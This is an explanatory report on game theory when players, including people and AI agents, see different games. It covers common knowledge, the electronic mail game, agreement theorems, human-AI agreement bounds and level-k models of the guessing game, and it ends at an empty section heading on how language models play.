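# Game theory for people and AI agents who see different games: misaligned perceptions, the models proposed for them, and what those models lack

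## What does standard game theory assume that players know?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each person's outcome also depends on what others choose. Economists apply it to auctions and price wars, political scientists to arms races, and computer scientists to programs that bid, negotiate or share a road. Most of the theory assumes that the players choose sensibly, that they all see the same game, and that everyone knows this about everyone else. People often fail to meet these conditions, and so do AI agents, which are programs that choose actions on their own in pursuit of a goal.

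### Games, best responses and equilibrium

A game consists of players, who make the decisions, and the actions, payoffs and information each player has. Payoffs are numbers that express how much a player likes each possible outcome. When choosing, each player has some information about the rules, the other players and any moves those players have already made. In the simplest format, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) calls the "strategic form", everyone chooses once and at the same time. To specify such a game, we list the players, the actions available to each, and a function for each player that assigns a payoff to every combination of actions.

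Two agents, Row and Column, can each cooperate on a joint project or defect. Each gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the defector gets 3 by exploiting the other's work, and the cooperator gets 0. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is an action that gives a player the highest payoff available against a given choice by the others. In the table, Row does best to cooperate if Column cooperates (4 rather than 3) and to defect if Column defects (1 rather than 0). A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which each player's action is a best response to the others' actions. In symbols, for two players with payoff functions u₁ and u₂, the pair (a, b) is a Nash equilibrium if u₁(a, b) ≥ u₁(a′, b) for every action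 a′ open to player 1, and u₂(a, b) ≥ u₂(a, b′) for every action b′ open to player 2. The game in the table, which game theorists call a stag hunt, has two equilibria in definite actions, one in which both players cooperate and one in which both defect.

Which of the two Row should aim for depends on what it expects Column to do. If Row thinks Column will cooperate with probability p, Row's average payoff is 4p from cooperating and 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1, from defecting. Cooperating is therefore better when p is above one half.

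A rational player here is one who chooses what is best by its own preferences, given its beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true. For example, if Row is convinced that Column will defect, Row acts rationally by defecting, even if it is wrong about Column.

### Complete information and common knowledge

Players have complete information when they know who is playing, what each player can do, and what everyone's payoffs are. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, the economist Harsanyi (1967) distinguished this from perfect information, which means knowing the moves already made. Bridge players have complete information because they know what wins, but they lack perfect information because they cannot see each other's cards. Harsanyi thought the game theory of his day had a major deficiency because it dealt almost only with complete information. His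 remedy was the Bayesian game, in which each player is one of several possible "types", each with its own payoffs and beliefs.

What players know about each other's knowledge also matters. A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, and common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class whose students all know that the instructor will be late, while each thinks that nobody else does. The fact that the instructor will be late is then mutual knowledge, and it becomes common knowledge once a student says it aloud in front of the others.

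The difference can change what people do, as a puzzle from the same entry shows. Suppose two diners in a group have sauce on their faces, and each diner can see every face except their own. Everyone can see at least one messy face, so everyone knows that somebody is messy, but nobody wipes their face. Then the cook announces that at least one diner is messy and says he will keep ringing a bell until the messy ones have wiped their faces. Nobody moves at the first ring. Each messy diner now reasons that if the one messy face they can see were the only one, its owner would have seen only clean faces and wiped at the first ring. Each concludes that their own face must be messy too, and both wipe at the second ring. Every diner already knew what the cook announced, but the announcement gave them knowledge about each other's knowledge.

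Standard game theory also assumes that players have a common prior, meaning that a single probability distribution lies behind all their beliefs, and their beliefs differ only because they have received different information. For example, two people might bet on whether a card from an ordinary deck is a heart. One thinks the chance is a quarter, while the other has glimpsed that the card is red and thinks it is a half. They have a common prior because the glimpse explains the difference. They would not have one if the second person had seen nothing extra and just had a hunch that the deck was full of hearts.

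### What players must know to be in equilibrium

*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) shows how little players need to know for Nash equilibrium. Game theorists had long supposed that it depends on common knowledge. Robert Aumann wrote in 1987 that "the common knowledge assumption underlies all of game theory", but he withdrew the claim in 1995.

If each player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others will do, then the players' actions form a Nash equilibrium. This is almost a restatement of the definition of Nash equilibrium. No player needs to know anything about the others' payoffs, or even whether the others are rational.

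Usually, though, players do not know what the others will do. They have probability distributions over the others' actions, which Aumann and Brandenburger call conjectures. In the older interpretation of mixed strategies, a player whose strategy is "heads with probability one half" tosses a coin to decide. Aumann and Brandenburger interpret the one half as the probability the opponent assigns to heads, while the player chooses a definite action. They then ask when the conjectures form an equilibrium.

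In a two-player game, the players' conjectures about each other's actions form an equilibrium in mixed strategies if there is mutual knowledge of both payoff functions, both players' rationality, and both conjectures. Common knowledge is not needed. Suppose Column thinks Row might play some action. Column knows Row's payoffs, knows that Row is rational, and knows what Row expects of Column. So the action must be a best response to Row's expectation, or Column would have ruled it out. The same argument works with the players exchanged. Every action to which either conjecture gives a positive probability is therefore a best response to the other conjecture, which is what defines an equilibrium in mixed strategies.

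With three or more players, the conditions are stricter. Payoffs and rationality must still be mutual knowledge, but the players also need a common prior, and their conjectures must be common knowledge. Aumann and Brandenburger show that it is not enough for any two players to agree about what a third will do. In one of their examples, Rowena and Colin play matching pennies. Each shows heads or tails, and one of them wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. A third player, Matt, can either bet on a match, which pays him 3 if he is right and nothing otherwise, or take a sure 2. In equilibrium, each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, independently of the other, so the bet is worth 1.5 and Matt should take the 2. But suppose Matt agrees that each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, yet believes that the two match with probability 3/4. The bet is then worth 2.25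 to him, so he takes it. All three players are rational and agree about what each individual player will do, and all of this is common knowledge, but they are not in equilibrium. They lack a common prior, because Matt believes the coins are correlated, Rowena and Colin do not, and no difference in information explains the disagreement. In a companion example, the players have a common prior and each knows the others' conjectures, but the conjectures are not common knowledge. Equilibrium fails there too, and adding any finite number of levels of "everyone knows that everyone knows" does not restore it.

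These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can also "blunder into" an equilibrium, as Aumann and Brandenburger put it, while knowing very little. In their theorems, "know" means only "assign probability 1 to", which makes the results stronger than if they had required absolute certainty. The demanding part is knowing another player's conjecture. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who knows the customer statistics that the salesman uses, and so knows what he expects of her, but they warn against making too much of it. The theorems also don't determine which equilibrium the players will reach. In the game between Row and Column, the conditions are met equally well whether each is sure that the other will cooperate or each is sure that the other will defect.

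### Two agents who would rather cooperate

Now let Row and Column keep the payoffs in the table, but let each be wrong about the other. Each believes that the other would get 4 from exploiting a cooperator and only 3 from joint cooperation, with the 1 and the 0 as before. Those are the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, the game in which defecting pays a player more whatever the other one does. The game as Row sees it looks like this, again with Row's payoff first:

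| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 4, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Row concludes that a rational Column will defect and that its own best response is to defect too. Column reasons the same way about Row. Both defect and get 1 each, although they would each have got 4 if both had cooperated.

The base game is the game as an outside observer with full information would write it down, here the first table. A subjective game is the game as one player sees it, such as Row's in the second table. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) calls this a "perceptual game", and a hypergame is a model made of several of them. A misperception is a difference between a player's subjective game and the base game, or between what a player believes another player's view to be and the other's actual view. Players' perceptions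 are misaligned when their subjective games differ.

Very little has to go wrong to produce this outcome. Row does not need to consider what Column believes about Row, because Row thinks Column will defect regardless. The two-player theorem does not apply, since neither agent knows the other's payoffs. But joint defection is also an equilibrium of the base game, and the simpler observation applies because each agent is rational, knows its own payoffs, and correctly expects the other to defect. Each is wrong about why the other defects, but their moves alone do not reveal the mistake.

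The psychologist Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, called this pattern a Perceptual Dilemma and argued that it had come to fit the Soviet-American arms race better than the prisoner's dilemma did. Both sides like mutual arms reductions best and disarming alone least, and each thinks the other would most like to be the only one armed. Row and Column meet all three conditions. The evidence that the superpowers did is less direct, because it relies on outsiders' estimates of what Soviet leaders wanted. Plous asked members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate Soviet and American leaders' preferences. An earlier study, *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous, 1985), combined a survey of the United States Senate with answers from stand-ins for the Soviet elite. Plous grants that for much of the Cold War both sides' preferences resembled a prisoner's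 dilemma.

### Three kinds of misperception

Row is wrong about the other player's preferences, but players can also be wrong about which actions are open to them or to others. Trencsenyi and colleagues give the example of a rock-paper-scissors player who does not recognise Scissors as a possible move. Under the usual scoring, this player will always choose Paper, which beats Rock and, as far as the player knows, can at worst tie. The player will then lose every round to an opponent who notices and plays Scissors. A player can also make the opposite error and count on an action that does not exist.

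The last kind of misperception is about the other player's beliefs. Suppose Row learns Column's true payoffs and assumes that Column has also learned Row's. Row now expects Column to cooperate, so Row cooperates. But Column still believes that Row is an exploiter, and defects. Row gets 0, which is worse than the 1 it got when it was also wrong about Column's preferences. Harsanyi called beliefs about another player's payoffs first-order expectations and beliefs about those beliefs second-order expectations. The series continues without end, and an error can enter at any step.

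The borders between these kinds depend partly on how one writes the game down. Harsanyi's example is an army that does not know how many guns the enemy has. If an enemy strategy is defined as "fire half of the guns", the army does not know what the strategy would do. If it is defined as "fire five hundred guns", the army does not know whether the enemy has that strategy at all. Harsanyi also treated uncertainty about options as uncertainty about payoffs, by giving an unavailable action a payoff so bad that nobody would choose it. That works for a player who wonders whether an option exists, but it is much less clear that it works for one who has never thought of the option.

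Misperception is different from a conflict of goals. In a real prisoner's dilemma, two players who see everything correctly also defect and get less than they could have had. Telling them more about each other would not help, because each already knows that the other gains by defecting. Row and Column, by contrast, could reach the better outcome if the true payoffs became common knowledge and each came to expect the other to cooperate. Real rivals may well have conflicting interests and also misjudge how much those interests conflict.

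In AI research, "misalignment" usually means that a system pursues goals other than those its developers or users intended. Trencsenyi and colleagues also write of "agent-agent" and "human-agent" misalignment, without defining either. In this report, agent-agent misalignment means that two or more AI agents have different subjective games, and human-agent misalignment means that a person and an AI system do. Suppose a user and an LLM agent (a program that acts through a large language model) both want a contract signed by Friday. If the agent wrongly believes that the user would accept a higher price to get it done, the two are misaligned in this sense, even though the agent is trying to do what the user wants.

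## Why is common knowledge so hard to reach?

Row and Column would both do better if their true payoffs were common knowledge. If they are in the same room, they can achieve this by telling each other. But if they communicate by messages that sometimes go missing, no number of messages and confirmations will produce common knowledge. In some games the remaining doubt is enough to stop them from cooperating at all.

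### The electronic mail game

The standard example comes from Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* works through a numerical version in which two players, Lizzi and Joanna, each choose A or B. On an ordinary day (probability 0.51), they get 2 each if both choose A. On a special day (probability 0.49), they get 2 each if both choose B, and a player who chooses A gets 0. On either kind of day, a player who chooses B alone gets −4, so B is the risky action.

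Only Lizzi learns which kind of day it is. On a special day, her computer automatically sends Joanna a message, Joanna's computer confirms it, Lizzi's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message goes missing. Suppose each message has a 1% chance of going missing. Each player sees how many messages her own computer has sent. On special days, an average of 99 messages arrive before one goes missing, yet Lizzi and Joanna always choose A.

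The argument starts with the case where Joanna has received no message. Either it is an ordinary day (probability 0.51), or it is a special day and Lizzi's first message was lost (0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049). An ordinary day is therefore about 99% likely, and Lizzi chooses A on ordinary days, so Joanna chooses A too.

Now take Lizzi on a special day, when her computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either her message went missing (0.01), or it arrived and Joanna's reply went missing (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). The probability that her own message went missing is

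0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0099) = 1 / (2 − 0.01) ≈ 0.5025.

If Joanna has received nothing, she chooses A. Even if she would choose B otherwise, Lizzi's average payoff from B is −4 × 0.5025 + 2 × 0.4975, or about −1.015. Lizzi gets 0 from A, so she chooses A.

Next, suppose Joanna has received one message, sent one reply, and heard nothing more. By the same calculation, the probability that her reply went missing is 0.5025. If it did, Lizzi has sent one message and received no reply, so she chooses A, as shown above. Joanna therefore chooses A too. The same reasoning then shows that Lizzi chooses A after sending two messages, and so on. However many messages a player has sent, she thinks it slightly more likely than not that her last one went missing, in which case the other player would choose A, so she chooses A as well.

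Rubinstein called the example paradoxical, and it is hard to believe that two people would still choose A after fifty confirmations. People who don't carry the reasoning through fifty steps may well choose B and would do better than Lizzi and Joanna.

The result also depends on the payoffs. Lizzi needs to be more than two-thirds sure that Joanna will choose B for B to be worth the risk, and she can be at most 49.75% sure when her last message has gone unanswered. If a player who chose B alone lost 1 instead of 4, Lizzi would only need to be one-third sure, and there would be an equilibrium in which each player chooses B as soon as she knows that the day is special. Row and Column need to be more than half sure of each other, and they would fall just short of that if there were also days on which defecting was best whatever the other did.

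Oddly, the confirmations cause the trouble. Suppose Lizzi's computer sends a single message and Joanna's computer never replies. Lizzi is then 99% sure that Joanna knows it is a special day. If Joanna chooses B whenever she gets the message, B gives Lizzi an average of 2 × 0.99 − 4 × 0.01 = 1.94. Once Joanna has the message, she knows that Lizzi will choose B. So there is an equilibrium in which both choose B when the message is sent and received. When Joanna's computer sends confirmations, a missing one makes Lizzi doubt that her message arrived, and each further confirmation leaves its sender with a similar doubt.

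### Two generals and a messenger

Computer scientists had known a similar puzzle since the 1970s. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) used it to study networks of computers that coordinate by sending messages. In the puzzle, two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have no plan in advance and can communicate only by a messenger, who may get lost or captured. Neither general will attack unless he is sure the other will too.

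No plan can guarantee a joint attack. If one could, there would be a smallest number of delivered messages after which the generals would attack. That number cannot be zero, because the second general would not know about the attack. The general who sent the last of these messages attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees that they attack together, the other general must attack even if it did not arrive. One message fewer would then have been enough, so the number was not the smallest, which is a contradiction. The generals therefore never attack, even on a night when the messenger gets through every time.

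Halpern later restated the argument as two theorems in *A computer scientist looks at game theory*. First, if there is no limit on how long a message may take, the arrival of a message can never become common knowledge. Second, if the generals have a plan that guarantees joint attacks, any attack they make is common knowledge between them. Each delivered message adds at most one level of "she knows that he knows", so no finite number of messages can produce common knowledge.

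The generals insist on certainty, which real commanders seldom have. Lizzi and Joanna accept some risk, since they only compare average payoffs, but they still fail to coordinate. So dropping the demand for certainty does not always solve the generals' problem.

### When almost common knowledge is good enough

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*, replaced knowledge with strong belief. A fact is common p-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone believes it this strongly, and so on without end. The chain of beliefs is still infinite, but each step allows some doubt.

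We can check every step at once by finding an event that happens only when the fact is true and that everyone considers at least p likely whenever it happens. In the single-message version, "the message arrived" is such an event with p = 0.99, because whenever the message arrives, Joanna is sure that it did and Lizzi is 99% sure. It is then common 0.99-belief that the day is special.

With unlimited confirmations, no event works for any p above 0.4975. For example, when exactly ten messages arrive, the event "at least ten messages arrived" has happened, but the player who sent the tenth thinks it slightly more likely that only nine arrived. The same problem arises for any other number.

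This explains why the number of levels is a poor guide to whether people can coordinate. After a hundred deliveries, Lizzi and Joanna have about a hundred levels of knowledge and still choose A. With a single message, Lizzi doesn't know that Joanna knows, but they can coordinate because the doubt stays small at every level. For players who know which game they are in, almost common knowledge is enough for them to coordinate when p is above the probability at which the risky action becomes the better choice. That probability is two-thirds for Lizzi and Joanna, and one half for Row and Column.

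It can therefore help to inform both players in the same way, as a mediator does in *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003). The players can then coordinate on the risky action even though the game is at most mutual knowledge, provided messages fail rarely enough given the payoffs. Adding players or making the timing more realistic does not help. In *Faulty Communication*, coordination still fails when more than two players meet in public but never all together.

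A public announcement does better than either, as in the example of the diners with sauce on their faces. Halpern and Moses, who tell the same puzzle about a father and his muddy children, add that the father's news would not have helped if he had told each child privately, without the others noticing. They also point out that the children do not need full common knowledge. If k children are muddy, k levels of "everyone knows" are enough for them to work out that they are muddy, and they have k − 1 before the announcement, whereas the generals need every level.

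People can also share common knowledge because they belong to the same community. Licensed drivers, for instance, all know what a red light means and know that other drivers know it. Designers can do something similar for computers by building the same information into each one before it joins a network. Computers that act only on what is in a shared memory have common knowledge of its contents. Imitating a public announcement by passing messages is much harder. Halpern and Moses prove that practical networks cannot reach common knowledge in the strict sense, because they cannot guarantee that everyone acts at exactly the same moment. Often, though, everyone only needs to act within a known period of time, which requires a weaker kind of common knowledge that can be reached.

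Another reply is that people often coordinate without any messages. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that two people who have to meet in a city but cannot talk beforehand may both go to its best-known landmark. He called such obvious choices focal points. They can help players choose between equilibria. With a single message, for example, acting on it and always choosing A are both equilibria for Lizzi and Joanna, and a habit of acting on messages would lead them to the first. But focal points cannot help with unlimited confirmations, because always choosing A is then the only equilibrium. They also depend on both people finding the same thing obvious, which is less likely if they see different games.

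### Disagreement that survives talk

Even if every message arrives and everyone is honest, people may still disagree, and how long they can do so depends on whether they have a common prior. Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that two people with the same prior cannot have different probabilities for an event if those probabilities are common knowledge. According to the announcement of CREST's *4th Paris Workshop on Game Theory and Language* (June 2026), each person's information partition, meaning which possibilities that person can tell apart, must also be common knowledge.

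To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that Ann gives the event probability q and Bob gives it probability r. Let M be everything that is common knowledge between them. Whatever further information Ann has, her probability is q, because otherwise q would not be common knowledge. Her prior probability of the event given M is the average of her probabilities over everything she might have learned, so it is also q. By the same reasoning, Bob's prior probability given M is r. If they have the same prior, these two probabilities are the same, so q = r. If their priors differ, q and r can differ.

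In the earlier example of two people betting on a heart, one puts the chance at a quarter and the other at a half. If the first person knows that the second has glimpsed the card's colour, she can infer from the answer "a half" that the card is red, and both now say a half. But if the second person saw nothing and just has a hunch about the deck, the first learns nothing about the card from his answer. They can keep repeating their estimates and still disagree. Economists dispute whether it is reasonable to assume a common prior, and without one Aumann's theorem does not guarantee agreement.

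*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) summarises two later results on how long agreement takes. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that, if there are finitely many possibilities, two people with a common prior agree after exchanging their estimates a finite number of times. Aaronson showed in 2005 that they need only on the order of 1/(ε²δ) messages to come within ε of each other with probability 1 − δ, however complicated the subject. This bound covers only the number of messages, and computing each one may be impractically hard.

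People can agree without pooling everything they know. Suppose two people each see a different one of two fair coins after a toss and have to estimate the chance that the coins match. Both say one half, so they agree immediately, though they could find the answer by telling each other what they saw.

### Agreement between a person and an AI system

Collina and colleagues replace the assumption of ideal Bayesian reasoners in these results with one that is easier to satisfy. In their example, a doctor and a machine learning model make predictions about patients. The model has learned from far more patients, but the doctor can observe things that are hard to enter as data, such as how a patient reacts to touch. Each day they take turns stating a prediction between 0 and 1 until their predictions are within ε of each other, and then both learn the actual outcome.

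Each party must meet a condition called conversation calibration. For example, on the days when the doctor said 0.4 in one round and the model answered 0.6 in the next, the outcomes must average 0.6. The same must hold for every such pair of numbers, in every round, and for the doctor's answers to the model. If both parties meet the condition, then over a long enough run of days they agree within 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days.

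The bound holds because each round of substantial disagreement lowers the squared error. If the doctor predicts 0.4, the model then predicts 0.6, and outcomes on such days average 0.6, the average squared error on those days falls by (0.6 − 0.4)² = 0.04. So a round in which the parties still differ by more than ε on more than a fraction δ of the days lowers the average squared error over all days by more than ε²δ. The error starts at no more than 1 and cannot go below zero, so there can be at most 1/(ε²δ) such rounds. For the same reason, the parties' final predictions are more accurate than either party's first ones.

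Even with this guarantee, conversations can be very long. To come within 0.1 of each other on 90% of days, the doctor and the model might need up to 1,000 rounds. For predictions about d quantities at once, the bound is d times as large. If they only need to agree on what to do, they can exchange recommended actions instead. They agree when each considers the other's recommendation at most ε worse than its own, and the bound falls to 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds in this example.

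The two parties don't need a common prior here, because both can correct themselves against the outcomes. Collina and colleagues show how to make any predictive model approximately calibrated in this way. They have to assume that the doctor is calibrated too, as a Bayesian with a correct prior would be. For a single conversation with no record of past outcomes, their guarantee covers two Bayesians who share a prior. So it could apply to a doctor and a model who see patients every day, but not to two governments with different priors negotiating one treaty.

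Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much N agents, some human and some AI, must communicate to agree about M objectives. Each objective has D possible states of the world and a function that gives every state a score between 0 and 1. The agents know the function but may disagree about which state is likely. They must bring their expected scores within ε of each other with probability above 1 − δ. They need not share a prior, but they must have common knowledge of which states each agent can tell apart, as in Aumann's theorem.

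In Nayebi's procedure, the agents exchange messages until their beliefs fit a single prior, and then use that prior to reach agreement as Aaronson's would. For agents with unlimited computing power, the number of messages is at most on the order of

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

The term MN²D comes from getting to a common prior. It can be very large, because D, the number of states, doubles with each added yes-or-no feature of the world. Twenty features give about a million states, and forty give about a trillion.

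These are upper bounds, so they do not show that agents have to communicate this much. Nayebi also proves that any procedure requires at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits in the worst case. Ignoring constant factors, one person and one AI system who must agree on five objectives to within 0.01 would need about 130 bits, which is less than a short text message. This lower bound does not depend on how far apart the agents' priors are, so it does not measure how much more communication different priors require.

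A different lower bound grows with the number of states, D. It applies to agents who first establish a common prior, and whose messages can each shift beliefs only by a limited factor. In the worst case, they need on the order of MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits, where ν is the distance between two agents' priors, measured by summing the absolute differences between the probabilities they give each state. If ν is 0.1, Dν is about 100,000 with twenty binary features and 110 billion with forty. Nayebi concludes that people should choose a small set of objectives for AI systems and concentrate on the situations that matter most for safety.

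The guarantees become much weaker when agents have limited computing power. For two agents with a common prior and very loose requirements, Nayebi's bound on the number of computing steps is far larger than the number of atoms in the universe. But this is an upper bound for one procedure, and real agents may find a faster one.

Talk also probably cannot always bring agents to a common prior. Nayebi's proof relies on disagreement eventually producing a message that surprises someone and rules out states they thought possible. But the two people who disagree about the card because of a hunch have no private information to reveal. Each can know exactly what the other will say, and no single prior gives both of their probabilities, a quarter and a half. One of them would have to abandon their prior, and Bayesian updating gives them no reason to.

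Both approaches address disagreement over facts, not over what the other party wants. Nayebi assumes that everyone scores the states the same way, and Collina and colleagues treat the doctor's preferences as known when the doctor and the model exchange recommended actions. Row and Column, however, are wrong about each other's preferences. They could treat each other's payoffs as unknown facts and exchange estimates of them, but unlike the doctor and the model, they may never find out whose estimate was right.

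## How do people and AI models reason about an opponent, and what do they expect of each other?

If talking does not settle what another player wants or believes, a player still has to predict what the other will do. Economists often study such predictions with a guessing game. Everyone in a group names a number from 0 to 100 at the same time, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. People who tie split it. Economists also call the game a beauty contest, because Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers try to pick the faces that other readers will find prettiest.

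### The equilibrium of zero

The average cannot be above 100, so two-thirds of it cannot be above 66.7. A guess above 66.7 never does better than 66.7 and sometimes does worse, so a rational player has no reason to make one. If all the players are rational and know that the others are too, the average cannot be above 66.7, and the same reasoning excludes guesses above 44.4. Each further step multiplies the limit by two-thirds, to 29.6 and then 19.8, and needs one more layer of "everyone knows that everyone is rational". With common knowledge of rationality, the only guess left is zero.

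*Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) gives a short proof that zero is also the only Nash equilibrium. Suppose there were an equilibrium in which people sometimes guess more than zero, and call the highest of these guesses k. Two-thirds of the average is then below k, so anyone who guesses k could improve their chances with a somewhat lower number. This contradicts the definition of an equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing their guess. Everyone guessing zero is an equilibrium, because anyone who switched to a positive guess would lose.

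A rational player who expects the others to average 37 should guess about 25 rather than zero, because zero would lose to anyone who guessed 25. Nearly everyone can understand the rules, so the guesses seem to reflect mainly what people expect of each other.

### What people guess

Nagel ran the game with groups of 15 to 18 people and a prize of 20 German marks, or about $13. In the four groups where the target was two-thirds of the average, 67 people in all, the first guesses averaged 36.7 and nobody guessed zero. About one guess in ten was above 67, which no rational player would choose. The best guess, given the others' guesses, would have been about 25.

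Many of the guesses fell near 33 or 22, with few in between. Two-thirds of 50 is 33.3, and two-thirds of that is 22.2, so it looks as if people started from the middle of the range and multiplied once or twice. In other groups, the average guess was 27 when the multiplier was one half and 60 when it was four-thirds. With four-thirds, the guesses again clustered around 50 times the multiplier or 50 times its square. This is evidence against the idea that people start from 100 and exclude bad guesses step by step, because with four-thirds there are no guesses to exclude.

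Each group played four rounds, and Nagel wrote all the guesses on the blackboard after each one. By the last round, the averages in the two-thirds groups had fallen to between 3 and 17. Nagel found no sign that people had learned to reason more deeply. Measured from the previous round's average instead of from 50, the most common guess was still about two steps down. A simpler rule fits about 73% of the adjustments in the groups that played with one half or two-thirds: people went further below the previous average if they had not gone far enough the last time, and less far if they had gone too far. People can therefore approach an equilibrium by adjusting to earlier results, without working out what it is.

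### Models of limited reasoning

Level-k models turn Nagel's pattern into a general theory. A level-0 player ignores the other players and picks a number at random, which gives 50 on average. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and best-responds to that, a level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1, and so on. If s_k is the guess of a level-k player, then

s_k = (2/3) × s_(k−1) = 50 × (2/3)^k.

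The level-1 guess of 33.3 leaves out the small effect of a player's own guess on the average. In a group of 17, the exact level-1 guess would be 32.7.

Level-k players become more wrong about other people as they reason more deeply. A level-3 player thinks everyone else is at level 2, although few people are, and so guesses 14.8, which is further from the best guess in Nagel's groups than the level-2 guess of 22.2.

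Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, avoid this problem. Their players also believe that nobody else thinks as deeply as they do, but they know how common each of the lower levels is. The share of players at level k follows a Poisson distribution,

f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!,

where τ is the average number of steps. This form fits the idea that each further step is harder, so that fewer people take it. A level-k player believes that the share of others at a lower level h is

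g_k(h) = f(h) / (f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k−1)),

and guesses two-thirds of the average this implies:

s_k = (2/3) × (g_k(0) s_0 + g_k(1) s_1 + … + g_k(k−1) s_(k−1)).

With τ = 1.5, for example, level 1 has one and a half times as many players as level 0. A level-2 player therefore thinks 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. She expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and guesses 26.7.

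| Level | Share of players if τ = 1.5 | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 (on average) | 50 (on average) |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |

The guesses of players who reason at even higher levels level off at about 22, which is two-thirds of the whole group's average, so further reasoning does not make their guesses worse. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) treats the two models as the ends of one scale. In its formula, a player gives less weight to levels further below her own, and one parameter sets how fast the weight falls. At one end of the scale, she sees only the level just below her, as in the level-k model. At the other, she sees all the lower levels in their true proportions. Halfway along the scale, a level-2 player guesses 25.

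Camerer and colleagues estimated τ from 24 sets of guessing-game data and got a median of 1.61. Values between 1 and 2 also fit nearly a hundred other games, including some in which people come close to equilibrium on the first try. In one of these, players decide at the same time whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them, and about as many enter as there is room for.

Quantal response equilibrium explains the same departures from Nash equilibrium in a different way. In McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, players choose better actions more often than worse ones but do not always choose the best. In the most common version, the probability of an action a is

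P(a) = e^(λu(a)) / Σ_b e^(λu(b)),

where u(a) is the average payoff from a, given how the others play, and the sum runs over all the actions b that the player has. The number λ measures how closely choices follow payoffs. At λ = 0 players choose at random, and as λ grows their play approaches a Nash equilibrium. If Row, from the earlier example, is sure that Column will cooperate, then cooperating is worth 4 and defecting 3. Row cooperates 73% of the time if λ is 1 and 95% of the time if λ is 3. In equilibrium, all the players know how often the others will choose each action, mistakes included. In the guessing game, some people then guess too high, everyone allows for it, and the average stays above zero.

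The models give different reasons why people don't play the Nash equilibrium. In the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models, everyone above level 0 responds perfectly to a wrong belief about the others. In a quantal response equilibrium, people hold correct beliefs but respond to them imperfectly. Only the wrong belief is a misperception, and it is about how other people think, since everyone still agrees on the rules and the payoffs.

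A good fit to the data does not show which explanation is right. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove that quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour in any game of the simple kind discussed here, unless researchers add assumptions about the errors. One way to make the theory testable is to use the formula above with the same λ for several games.

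The cognitive hierarchy model predicts guesses poorly when only two people play. The lower guess always wins, so zero is the best choice whatever a player expects the opponent to do. In the model, everyone above level 0 chooses zero, which is 78% of players if τ is 1.5. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played two such games, and only 16 ever chose zero. Camerer and colleagues also report far fewer zeros than their model predicts. Many people who guess 33 in a larger group may therefore not have worked out how the game rewards guesses, and may have thought little about the other players.

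### What these models leave out

These models describe how deeply or precisely a player reasons, and they all assume that the players see the same game. If someone mishears the rule and thinks that the winning number is four-thirds of the average, a single step of reasoning from 50 takes her to 66.7. A researcher who assumed that she knew the rule would conclude that she barely reasons, although she reasons just as well as the people who said 33.

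Players can also care about something other than the prize. Some players in Nagel's four-thirds version wrote that they were trying to pull the average down, or that a split prize was too small to make the obvious answer worth giving. Their payoffs differed from those on the instruction sheet, so their level of reasoning explains little of what they did.

Deeper reasoning doesn't correct a mistake about the game either. Row wrongly believes that Column would gain by exploiting a cooperator. If Row expects Column to choose at random, cooperating and defecting are both worth 2 on average. If Row reasons one step deeper, it expects Column to best-respond to a random Row. Under the payoffs that Row attributes to Column, that best response is to defect, so Row defects too, which is the wrong choice. Row makes the same choice at every deeper level.

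Even within a single game, a person's level can change with the opponent. Barak and Costa-Gomes cite an experiment by Agranov and colleagues in which people guessed lower against graduate students than against undergraduates. The same people can evidently take more steps when they expect more of their opponents. So a guess of 33 may mean either that someone cannot reason further or that she thinks the others won't.

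### How language models play

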